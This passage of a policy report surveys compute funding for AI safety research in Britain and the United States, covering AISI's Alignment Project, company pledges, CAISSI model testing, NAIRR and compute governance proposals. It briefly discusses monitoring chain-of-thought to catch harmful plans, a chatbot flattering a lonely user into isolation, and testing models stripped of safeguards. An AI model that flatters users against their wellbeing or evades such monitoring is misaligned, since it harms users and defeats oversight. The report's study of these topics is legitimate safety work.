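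Three of the projects that AISI describes show how widely compute needs can vary. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using the economics of incentives to work out rules for AI systems. Much of that work is theory, which needs few chips. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, to make the outcome of training easier to predict. They plan to test their method "at meaningful scale", which will take far more compute. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. If LawZero trains both components itself, it could also need a lot of compute.

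#### How AISI chose the projects

Applicants first sent a short proposal. AISI checked that they were eligible, then judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, original and of practical use, and whether the team was likely to deliver. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applications.

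Each shortlisted team then worked with an AISI researcher, called a research sponsor, to improve its plan and budget. The timetable allowed four weeks for this. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and AISI funded 60 projects in eight countries. Roughly one in thirteen applicants won funding, compared with about three in five shortlisted teams.

Research sponsors did not sit on the panel that judged the final proposals. This rule makes sense, because people who have spent a month improving a proposal may struggle to judge it fairly. AISI staff still had a lot of influence over the projects, since they decided what counted as relevant and helped shape every shortlisted plan.

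The companies could also have some influence. AISI's *How to apply* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria, but doesn't explain how AISI combines those scores with the panel's. Applicants funded by DSIT sign a standard agreement with it, while other funders may set their own terms. *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, from the aggregator Particle.news, reports that OpenAI promised not to influence the choice of projects. OpenAI joined publicly on the day AISI announced the winners, so its promise would matter more in a later round.

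Credits may be especially useful to small teams because a team with credits doesn't have to pay for compute before its grant money arrives. AISI normally pays grants monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its progress, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can cover a large cloud bill for a month, but a small nonprofit may not be able to.

Project length limits what researchers can do with the compute. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that AISI funds directly, and six to 24 months for the programme as a whole. In four months a team can test finished models or retrain small ones, but it would struggle to hire staff, train several models from scratch and analyse them.

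#### The second round

The second round did not take place as planned. When AISI announced the first awards in February 2026, it promised to open applications again that summer. By August it had closed applications and called a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

AISI gave no reason. The first round may have used up the money. In February AISI described the £27 million as the total available, but it now says the first round "awarded" over £27 million to more than 60 projects. That would be about £450,000 each, which is plausible given the size of the grants. If so, a second round would need new contributions, and a research team planning several years of work can't count on the project for compute.

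AISI has also run smaller grant programmes. AISI's *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund, which opened in 2025 and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as AI misuse and cyberattacks. AISI could add compute to these grants case by case but set no amount aside.

### The agreement with Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has let AISI test its most capable models since the institute began in November 2023. In December 2025 the two signed a memorandum of understanding, which usually has little or no legal force, to do research together as well. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) names three topics for the joint research and sets out what the company promised: shared models, data and ideas, joint publications, and technical discussions between the two teams.

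One topic is how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the text that many models write while working through a problem. If this text reflects how the model reaches its answer, a person or another program can spot a harmful plan in it before the model acts. Researchers from AISI and Google DeepMind had already written a paper on this method with colleagues from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its title called the method a "new and fragile opportunity".

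The two teams will also study "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows its instructions but harms the user's wellbeing. For instance, a chatbot could give a lonely person the constant agreement they ask for and leave them more isolated. To study this, researchers need to know how people respond over time, so volunteers and conversation data may be harder to get than chips.

The last topic is how AI might affect the economy. Researchers will simulate real tasks from different kinds of work, and experts will check and score them. The teams will then sort the tasks by features such as complexity, hoping to predict the long-term effects on jobs.

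Isaac and Larter did not mention compute. This may not matter much for these topics, because researchers can do most of the work by sending prompts to a finished model. Google DeepMind would presumably run the model itself, but the announcement does not specify who pays for that or whether there is a limit.

Compute would matter more if the partners wanted to examine a model's internals or retrain it. "Access to our proprietary models" could mean anything from an ordinary user account to a copy of the weights. Isaac and Larter wrote that work on chain of thought complements the study of a model's internals, but they did not list the study of internals among the three topics.

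The announcement also gives no end date, no number of staff and no rule about who approves joint publications. An informal agreement lets the partners change topics quickly when a new problem appears. But AISI can't rely on it for a long experiment if Google DeepMind is free to reduce AISI's access halfway through.

### Nvidia's donation

Nvidia announced its $250 million donation on 14 October 2026. It will pay for $50 million of computing a year for five years, which could mean a few hundred to a few thousand chips, depending on the price it uses. Nvidia plans to buy the capacity from cloud companies in Britain that belong to its partner programme, and those companies will host it in the UK.

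The donation is for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia lists making agents secure, making open models secure, and reducing real-world threats as its three themes. Researchers will build sandboxes, which are closed environments where an agent can act without affecting anything outside. They will also develop standard safety tests that other teams can repeat.

Researchers can do this work with open models on rented machines. A team that wanted to test OpenAI's or Anthropic's agents would have to arrange access separately.

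#### Who will get it

Most of the compute will go to what Nvidia calls the wider British AI safety and security research community. The rest will go to three groups: the British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), led by the University of Oxford; the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), led by University College London; and Imperial College London, which will work on safety engineering and robotics.

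Nvidia did not name AISI as a recipient, and the published terms give the institute no share and no role in choosing who gets the rest, though it could count as part of the wider community. The donation seems to be mainly for universities and other researchers, although CNA describes it as a pledge to Britain. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, welcomed it as a vote of confidence in British research on AI safety.

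At face value, the $250 million donation is worth about £187 million, more than the £120 million of new public money for AISI. The comparison overstates the donation's value, because AISI can spend the public money on whatever it needs. Even so, a single chipmaker could play a large part in British safety research over the next five years.

Two of the named groups, BOLD and SOFAIR, have broader aims than safety. They appear to be the laboratories that UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, launched with up to £60 million. University College London's laboratory is to develop open-source AI for widely available hardware. Oxford's is looking for ways to let AI systems learn without vast central data centres. Either laboratory's work could make AI systems safer, more capable or both.

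Nvidia has promised that its compute will be used only for research on the safety and security of agents, but it has not published a definition of such research. The Center for AI Safety refuses projects on its cluster that make a model safer only by making it more capable. If BOLD trained an agent to adapt more quickly to new surroundings so that it made fewer dangerous mistakes, the Center for AI Safety's rule would probably exclude the project, though it might fit Nvidia's description.

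#### What Nvidia gains, and what is still open

Nvidia benefits from the donation. The cloud companies that provide the compute are its customers, so some of the money may come back to it as chip orders. Some of the research will also use Nvidia's OpenShell, a program for running agents securely, and Sentry, a reference design. Nvidia can fix any faults the researchers find, or advertise the result if they find none. The work can still be useful to everyone else, particularly since OpenShell is open software that other people can inspect.

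Several important terms are still missing. Nvidia's announcement states that the choice of providers, the technical design and the commercial terms are "to be agreed". Nvidia has also not published:

- the share for each of the three groups
- the type of chip
- the price at which it will count each GPU-hour
- how other researchers can apply, and who will choose among them
- whether unused compute carries over to the next year

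Some of these gaps are normal for a new programme, and a company can hardly name its suppliers before negotiating with them. But researchers who want to start in 2027 would be wise to plan on other sources of compute too.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the government announced that it would set up the AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. The lab is part of a £165 million programme, and the remaining £65 million will pay for better monitoring of biological threats and for medical defences against the most dangerous pathogens.

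OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the laboratory up to £200 million between them. The Treasury describes all of this as model credits, but *Great Britain*, a fuller account in The St Kitts Nevis Observer that appears to reproduce the government's own text, lists other support too. OpenAI will provide £100 million in compute and model credits. It will also give the laboratory access to its most capable relevant models through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will provide "up to" £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support.

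The two promises therefore differ in how firm they are and what they cover. OpenAI has named a fixed sum, while Anthropic has named only a maximum, and some of Anthropic's contribution may be engineers' time rather than computing. Only OpenAI has mentioned compute separately from model credits, and it has not published how it will divide the £100 million between the two. That split will affect whether the laboratory can train its own biological models.

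Two other companies will contribute but have not named a sum. Basecamp Research, a London start-up, will provide its biological AI models and expertise. Google DeepMind's scientists will work with the laboratory on research. The company also "will look to" provide access to its Gemini models and to specialised scientific models, which is a weaker commitment than the other companies have made.

By headline value, the companies are giving twice as much as the state, but the £100 million of public money will have to pay for the biologists and the equipment. Even at face value, Anthropic's maximum contribution is about 1% of the more than $12 billion in operating expenses that CNA reports for the company last year.

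Much of the laboratory's work will also fall outside safety research. It will begin by using AI to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. This work could save many lives if someone used an AI model to help create a pathogen, but it would not make the model safer. The laboratory's wider mission includes understanding biological risks from AI, so it may study the models too. The government hasn't published how much of the budget or the credits will go to studying AI's biological risks.

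The laboratory will be an independent nonprofit, whereas AISI is part of a government department. The laboratory will work closely with public bodies such as the UK Health Security Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which should benefit from what it develops. But the credits are for the laboratory, and nothing in the announcement allows AISI to use them.

The government has also not published how long the credits last, how OpenAI and Anthropic will price them, or whether the laboratory can use them to look for dangerous abilities in the two companies' models. A scientific advisory committee will support the laboratory, but the government has yet to name its members or say whether they will help decide which projects get the credits.

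## What has the United States arranged?

The US government has separate arrangements for access to models and for compute, and they serve different people. The Commerce Department's testing centre has agreements with five AI developers to examine their models, but the announcements don't mention compute. Companies have pledged large amounts of compute to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science. The separate National AI Research Resource gives academic researchers in many fields access to computing.

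| | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing centre's regular allocation | $10 million | One year | Staff, tests and everything else |
| Testing centre's award from a federal technology fund | $10 million | Two years | Testing tools, guidance and research |
| Operations centre of the National AI Research Resource | $35 million | Five years | Coordination and user support |
| Company pledges to the Genesis Mission | $2.4 billion | No overall period given | AI tools and compute credits for science |

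The testing centre, first called the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

### The testing agreements

The centre signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under each memorandum of understanding, it would receive major new models before and after their public release. The centre and the companies would also jointly study how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, said the centre also planned to work closely with AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

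Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect orders from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not list the changes, but it put more weight on national security than in 2024, when it described the work in terms of safety risks and ways to mitigate them. One stated purpose in 2026 is to help the government understand how American AI compares with that of other countries. The agreements still include joint research, though its focus may have moved towards security.

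By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that the public could not yet use. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Safeguards include the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and the filters that block them. An ordinary version may refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, so testers use a version without safeguards to find out what someone could learn from the model if they got around its safeguards.

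Neither announcement mentions compute, though the agreements themselves could cover it, since the announcements are only summaries. If the agreements omit compute, that would matter little for most tests of finished models, but someone still has to pay for the tokens, and NIST did not specify who.

Compute matters more for classified tests, which the 2026 agreements also support. These tests must run on machines the government has cleared for secret material. Either the developer supplies a cleared system, or the government hosts the model's weights on its own machines, as OpenAI planned for o1 on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos. If the government hosts the weights, it needs enough suitable chips to run the model at the scale of the test. Evaluators from other agencies can take part in the centre's work, so one of those agencies might lend a machine, but NIST did not describe any such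 arrangement.

The agreements are voluntary, like the self-policing pact that Trump asked AI companies to accept in September 2026. The centre therefore can't require companies to provide compute or act on its findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the May agreements later that month, without explanation.

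Outsiders can't easily tell how much the centre has learned through this access. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with two recent releases listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by the American centre. AISI may have found more because it has more than three times the staff. But the companies choose what goes in these documents, some of the centre's work is secret, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

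### What the centre runs its tests on

The centre appears to depend on commercial suppliers for at least part of its computing. In March 2026 it looked for companies that could run open models on its behalf. NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), a notice meant to survey the market before a purchase, explains that the centre needs this service for its task of checking open models for national security risks.

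Several requirements reflect the needs of testing. The supplier would have to offer a newly released model within a few business days, because people can download an open model as soon as it comes out. The supplier would also have to check that each model was running correctly, since a badly configured model can score lower than it should and look safer than it is. It could not keep records of the centre's prompts or the model's answers, and all the equipment would have to be in the United States.

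The centre also wanted "raw" access to the models. Chat services normally wrap a user's message in a template that marks who is speaking and when the model should reply. Without the template, a tester can give the model any text to continue, which sometimes brings out behaviour that the chat format suppresses.

The most demanding requirement was direct access to GPUs on which the centre could run any program. With this access, its researchers could read an open model's activations or retrain it, as well as send it prompts. The notice did not state how many GPUs the centre wanted or for how long.

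NIST wanted a service that could expand rapidly without the centre having to reserve all its capacity in advance, rather than dedicated compute. This suits an evaluator whose work comes in bursts, with thousands of runs after an important release and much less in between, and it avoids paying for idle chips. But the supplier may have no spare capacity when the centre needs it, and NIST posted the notice around the time of the early-2026 GPU shortage.

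The notice also covers only part of the centre's work. Its security rules are for sensitive but unclassified information, so classified tests would need other machines. The notice would also not cover closed models unless their developers agreed to put the weights on the supplier's system.

NIST expected to award a contract by the end of June 2026, though the notice did not commit the government to anything. It is unclear whether NIST awarded the contract.

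### A budget of $10 million

CAISI received $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before. These figures come from FedScoop's report on a July 2026 House hearing, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts this year's total at about $15 million because the centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. The fund pays for technology projects across the federal government.

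The loan appears to be the award that the General Services Administration (GSA), which houses the fund, announced in July 2024. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) lists the award's purposes as building evaluation tools, testing models and their safeguards, writing guidance and doing technical research. All of these except writing guidance can require compute, but GSA did not specify how much of the money was for compute.

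Comparisons with Britain's AISI depend on whether the loan is counted. The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) puts the centre's $10 million at about an eighth of AISI's annual budget. Transformer includes the loan and reports that AISI has almost six times as much as the centre. Both ratios imply that AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

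If CAISSI spent its whole $10 million allocation on chips, it could rent only about 490 H100s for a year at the one-year contract price of $2.35 per GPU-hour that SemiAnalysis reported, and it would have nothing left for staff. If it spent a tenth of the allocation, $1 million, it could rent about 426,000 GPU-hours at the same price, enough for 21 training runs like those of Tice and colleagues. The same $1 million would pay for nearly 11,800 runs of AISI's network attack test at $85 each. The budget can therefore pay for a good deal of testing but little training of models from scratch.

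Congress may increase the centre's funding. A bill to establish the centre permanently in law would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. According to FedScoop, he proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Two people familiar with the talks instead blamed a House rule that caps the amount at $20 million for now, according to Transformer.

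Extra money for the centre may well go to salaries before compute. When Obernolte asked Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, whether the centre had enough resources, Kratsios agreed that it could use more but talked about recruitment. People who can test advanced models can earn much more at the companies that make them. Without them, the centre would have limited use for chips.

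### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery. The programme brings together the government's supercomputers, laboratories and data with AI models and researchers. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, the official guide to the programme's research challenges, says the White House science office coordinates the programme. The department started the work and is building a shared platform to give scientists access to data, compute and AI tools.

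In July 2026 the administration extended the Genesis Mission to more than 15 agencies and announced over $5 billion in federal support, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The same month, the Department of Energy (2026) reported more than $800 million in commitments from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, which links agencies with companies. Those commitments included compute and credits, access to AI models, expertise and some direct funding.

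#### What the eleven companies pledged

A much larger set of pledges followed on 8 October 2026, when eleven companies promised the consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits. MeriTalk lists the amounts:

| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion |
| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic, Google | $150 million each |
| AMP, Emerald AI | $100 million each |
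| Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe, Micron | $50 million each |

It is unclear whether these sums include any of the $800 million from July.

The companies are giving computing and software rather than cash. The Vanguard USA reports that the White House fact sheet did not specify over what period the contributions would be delivered, how they would be divided among agencies or how the companies valued them.

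To see how much these gaps matter, suppose the whole $2.4 billion is compute. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, it would cover 960 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 110,000 chips for one year or about 22,000 for five years. If the companies instead valued the compute at Azure's hourly price of $12.29, the five-year figure would fall to about 4,500 chips. Whatever the price and period, the real amount of compute is probably lower than this method suggests, because the $2.4 billion also includes software and other tools.

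Two companies, including Nvidia, have released some of their own terms. Nvidia will spread its $1 billion over five years (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*). The money will go to universities, to cloud companies that run work for government programmes, and to quantum computing, but Nvidia has not published how much each will get. The plan averages $200 million a year, four times what Nvidia promised British safety researchers six days later. Unlike the British donation, which has a stated safety purpose, the American one is for science in general.

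Amazon's cloud business will provide up to $50 million in credits over three years. Federal science agencies and their research partners can propose projects that fit the government's scientific priorities. Amazon will apply the credits to the winners' existing contracts so they don't have to negotiate new ones, but a team without a contract may have to arrange one first. Nothing in MeriTalk's account suggests that Amazon will reserve machines for the programme.

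#### Can safety researchers use it?

The published accounts describe the pledges as support for research in areas such as energy, health and space. They don't mention AI safety, so it is unclear whether safety research would qualify. A project that made AI more reliable for running a laboratory or a power grid might qualify as science and also help prevent harm. It would be harder to argue that a study of whether AI agents deceive their users qualifies, unless it fitted one of the programme's official challenges.

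On the day of the pledges, the Department of Energy announced $159 million for 12 second-phase projects, including work on fusion energy, quantum computing, chip design and scientific software. The awards so far give some idea of the programme's priorities, but they are separate from the companies' credits, so they are only indirect evidence of how agencies will use the credits.

The rules for an earlier round would also have made it hard for small safety groups to take part. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that large teams needed a private-sector partner to apply for a share of $293 million. The department encouraged small teams to have one but did not require it. Allen and Taufer point out that the first deadline came about six weeks after applications opened, which favoured institutions that already had partners and administrative staff.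 A small nonprofit might struggle to meet that deadline, particularly if its research involved criticising the companies it needed as partners.

CAISSI might be able to use the Genesis Mission through its parent institute, NIST, which joined in August 2026 (NIST, 2026). But NIST is running two of its efforts through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure. Work on protecting infrastructure could overlap with safety research. Membership connects NIST to the programme's resources but doesn't guarantee CAISSI any of them.

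Even one percent of the pledges, at face value, would be $24 million, more than twice the centre's annual allocation. How useful this would be to the centre depends on how much of it came as cloud credits rather than as credits for one company's models.

Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to another department, such as Energy, partly because the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. The Department of Energy owns several of the country's largest public supercomputers, so a transfer could make it easier for the centre to get the compute it lacks. The discussions are at an early stage, and Transformer does not expect a move soon.

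The planned supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory is also part of the Genesis Mission. Argonne expects it to be the world's largest AI computing resource dedicated to science, engineering and medicine, and Smith reports that Nvidia has agreed to supply GPUs. The laboratory has asked for ideas on how to govern the centre and how universities and medical centres might share it. That gives the government a chance to reserve time for safety research before private investors and other users claim the capacity.

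One scheme linked to the programme does seem to involve testing. *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that a computing platform called National Compute will offer researchers $100 million in credits and run a service called Grid Defense, which tests advanced AI systems before agencies adopt them. Each agency will have its own confidential criteria, so developers can't train their models on the answers.

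This would count as safety research, but the compute for individual users looks small. People with government, military or university email addresses can apply for access to Grid Defense, and each would receive $100 in credits, enough for 40 GPU-hours at $2.50 each. MeriTalk's account also needs confirmation, because it reports in its headline that OpenAI, Anthropic and AMD are giving more than $1 billion together, but the amounts it lists add up to only $850 million.

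### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers access to computing, data, models and training. Like Britain's AI Research Resource, it serves people who could not otherwise afford enough compute. It draws on many public and private providers, whereas the British scheme is built around state-funded machines.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched NAIRR as a pilot in 2024. According to Allen and Taufer, it supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. NSF reports over 800 research projects and more than 25 private-sector partners, including large technology companies and nonprofits. These totals don't show how much computing each project received, so we can't tell from them whether NAIRR could support an experiment as large as the one Tice and colleagues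 ran.

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre (Bruch, 2026). The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The staff will coordinate the organisations that provide computing, run the website where researchers find it, train users, and help turn the pilot into a permanent service.

The award averages $7 million a year. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, it pays for operations, management and coordination, but not for research or buying infrastructure. The award therefore doesn't add any chips, and the compute NAIRR can offer will still depend on what agencies and companies contribute.

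NAIRR's long-term future was also uncertain when NSF invited bids for the centre in September 2025. Congress had not yet authorised a full-scale version, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. A safety team planning several years of experiments would need to know that the programme will continue and that its providers will keep contributing.

NSF's announcement of the operations centre doesn't mention a share of compute for safety research. NSF could create one through its calls for proposals, by reserving hours for safety projects or judging them separately. Otherwise, safety researchers would have to compete with people from every field that uses AI. They might do well, but they could not count on a fixed amount of compute from year to year.

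Access also tends to favour universities that are already strong. Allen and Taufer found that between 2014 and 2023 the leading research universities had about 71% of the users of NSF's shared computing and used around three-quarters of the computing time. Those figures mostly predate NAIRR and cover all computing-based research. They suggest that opening a public resource to everyone won't by itself bring in small institutions, and many groups that study AI safety are small nonprofits rather than universities.

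Some American academics get support for safety research from Britain's Alignment Project. Researchers in the United States may find it simpler to seek compute for alignment work from that project than from an American programme that serves all of science.

### Other governments

Several other governments take part in these programmes, but their contributions are hard to measure in compute. Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes back the Alignment Project, but they may be funding salaries and other costs rather than computing, since the only cloud credits that AISI has traced to a supplier come from Amazon.

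Japan became the Genesis Mission's first international participant in June 2026, when it launched a $1 billion partnership on AI for science with the US Department of Energy, according to GovConWire. GovConWire does not report how much of the partnership is compute or whether safety researchers can use it. The Canadian and Australian contributions are probably far smaller, but they go to a programme devoted to alignment.

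## Where does shared compute fit among compute governance proposals?

A company that donates compute or opens its cluster to government researchers changes who can use the chips but comes under no new supervision, so sharing is one of the milder forms of compute governance. Under other proposals, governments would buy chips themselves, tax them, let companies have them only if they accept oversight, or pool them in a laboratory run by several countries. Most of these would give governments more control than sharing does, but they would cost more or face stronger opposition.

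### Why compute is a usable lever

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues set out the standard case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that governments can control compute more easily than the other things AI developers need, such as data, algorithms and skilled people. The 19 authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI, agreed on this but disagreed about which policies would be desirable.

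Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its building needs permits and a grid connection. However, a determined owner could put the cluster underground at extra cost, and an inspector who finds the building still won't know what is running inside.

Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Two users can't use the same hour of processing on a chip, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm or set of weights at almost no cost. Dedicated compute depends on this property, because it requires a company to reserve chips for safety research.

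People can also count chips and measure their speed, whereas nobody has a good way to count talent. A pledge in GPU-hours makes much more use of these measurements than a pledge in dollars.

Finally, very few companies make the most advanced chips. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. A government with influence over one of these firms can affect supply in most of the world.

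Governing AI through compute will probably become less effective over time. Better algorithms and chips reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and some specialised models may be dangerous without much compute. A 2023 order by President Biden allowed for such models by requiring developers to report those trained mainly on biological data with more than 10²³ operations, compared with 10²⁶ for ordinary models.

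### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Visibility is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Biden's order served this purpose until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act also serves it and is still in force. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* describes how compute thresholds like those in the order and the Act pick out the models that should face extra testing before release.

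Allocation means changing who gets compute and what they get it for. Britain does this when it gives researchers free computing time through the AI Research Resource. Export controls are also a form of allocation, since they keep chips away from particular countries.

Enforcement means preventing or punishing rule-breaking. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department introduced a rule that Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, describes as a first step towards blocking Chinese firms from clusters that could train advanced models. Prosecutors also enforce the chip rules. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Sastry and colleagues also explored technical methods,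 such as chips that can't be linked into very large clusters, or that start a risky training run only when several parties agree.

Commitments to share compute belong under allocation, where the Leverhulme Centre puts grants and publicly owned data centres. Donated compute has the same effect, except that the company decides how much to give.

The best argument for this kind of allocation is differential technological development, which means developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. As a given ability gets cheaper, more people will be able to reach it on chips too ordinary for any government to control. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the large clusters that governments can influence to build defences first, for example against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. If that is the reason for sharing compute, an hour of it is more useful early than late, and a pledge spread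 evenly over five years delivers it too slowly.

The case for giving compute rather than money is weaker. Many economists think there are good theoretical reasons to prefer cash to gifts in kind. A safety team with cash could, for example, hire an engineer if it needed one more than it needed chips. Compute has a clear advantage mainly when it comes with access to a closed model or when there are no machines to rent.

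### What sharing adds to the other two

A government learns nothing about a company's own training runs by accepting its donated compute. Nvidia, for instance, did not offer to report on its own activities when it announced its British donation. If the donor is also the cloud provider, it may even get information from the researchers.

Government staff could learn more from joint work on a developer's own cluster. With accounts on the machines, they might see how many chips other jobs use, notice that a large run has started, or learn how the company stores its weights. They would also get to know the engineers, who could explain the logs.

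How much of this would reach a regulator depends on the agreement. The developer could confine the visitors to a separate part of the cluster, and a confidentiality clause could stop them from passing on what they learned. Even without such limits, they would see only one company's machines, and only while the project lasted. Biden's order, by contrast, covered every large developer in the country. It required reports of large training runs, safety test results, and the location of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days.

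Sharing compute does very little directly to enforce AI rules. A government can't use donated chips to stop a company from training a dangerous model, and a company that breaks a voluntary agreement can leave it. The indirect contribution could be larger, because researchers could use shared compute to develop a reliable test for dangerous abilities that a later law could require companies' models to pass.

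### Stronger designs than a pledge

| Design | Who pays | Can a company refuse? | What the state learns about the company's own training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The company | Yes | Nothing from a donation, possibly something from joint work |
| Public compute | Taxpayers | It has no part in it | Nothing |
| Chips on condition of oversight | The company | Only by going without the chips | Planned runs, security, chip use and test results |
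| Levy on compute | Whoever buys or uses the computing | No | What it has to declare for tax |
| Allied partnership or international laboratory | Member states, perhaps with companies | Depends on whether the project replaces private ones | Whatever it does inside the project |

#### Public compute

Governments are the main proponents of public compute, and Britain and the United States already provide some. Governments can build machines or buy credits from cloud companies. Sastry and colleagues point out that credits are quicker to arrange because they need no new institution, but can strengthen the largest cloud providers. That matters more to Britain than to the United States, where those providers are based.

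Deciding who owns a shared machine also doesn't settle who makes its rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats public computing programmes as a possible commons, a resource that its users manage together. It builds on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had kept going for centuries. In these cases, most users could help change the rules, monitors answered to the users, and penalties started small. For a safety research machine, research teams might elect the committee that sets job priorities, and a team that misused its computing hours might lose some of them before losing them all.

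Britain's and America's programmes are some way from self-government, because a public agency sets the main rules. Self-government would also be awkward for a government institute that needs to go ahead of other users before a model's release.

Public compute also has support outside the richest countries. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, recommends a strategy for giving public-interest projects the compute to develop, adapt and run AI systems.

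The main objection to public compute is its cost relative to what it achieves. The government has to keep buying new machines to avoid falling far behind AI companies, and even a very good public machine gives it no control over what those companies train.

#### Chips on condition of oversight

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using the chips as an incentive. A company could assemble enough advanced chips for one of the largest training runs only if it accepted supervision. He would introduce the requirements gradually:

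- The company tells the government about a planned run and later has to show that the risk is acceptable.
- It protects the weights to a set standard.
- Auditors of the largest data centres receive anonymised reports on how the chips are being used.
- Independent bodies such as AISI test the model, and a regulator may eventually decide whether the company can release it.

Belfield would extend the same bargain to countries. An international agency would certify each country's rules, and countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. He models this on the nuclear non-proliferation regime and argues that the AI supply chain is easier to control because many steps have only one to three manufacturers.

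Safety research could fit into this scheme without a separate pledge. A regulator that already controls access to chips could require a company to host government researchers or contribute a share of its compute as one of the conditions of access.

The main objection is that licensing protects the companies that already have licences. Sastry and colleagues list barriers to competition, the concentration of power and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator, as risks. Belfield answers that licensing would affect only five to ten very large companies, and each only once or twice a year. That keeps the burden off small firms today, but it does not help a new company that wants to join that group.

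The scheme also assumes that better models will keep needing enormous clusters. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if developers could spread training over many small sites or use far fewer chips. A company that already owns a large cluster could also keep using it, so the threat applies mostly to its next purchase.

Britain would struggle to run such a scheme alone. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* describes Britain as home to no major AI developer, and although Google DeepMind is based in London, its parent company is American. The British government also can't deny chips to data centres in the United States. A voluntary agreement may therefore be the strongest arrangement available to Britain unless the United States acts too.

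#### A levy on compute

A levy would charge companies for the chips they buy or the computing they use. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists options for American lawmakers, including taxes on computer equipment, cloud computing and tokens, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. He doesn't recommend any one of them.

Even a tiny levy would raise more than the donations to British safety research. The 13 American data centres in Epoch AI's count held the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s. A charge of one cent per chip-hour of capacity would work out as follows:

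- 2,500,000 chips × 8,760 hours = 21.9 billion chip-hours a year
- 21.9 billion × $0.01 = $219 million a year

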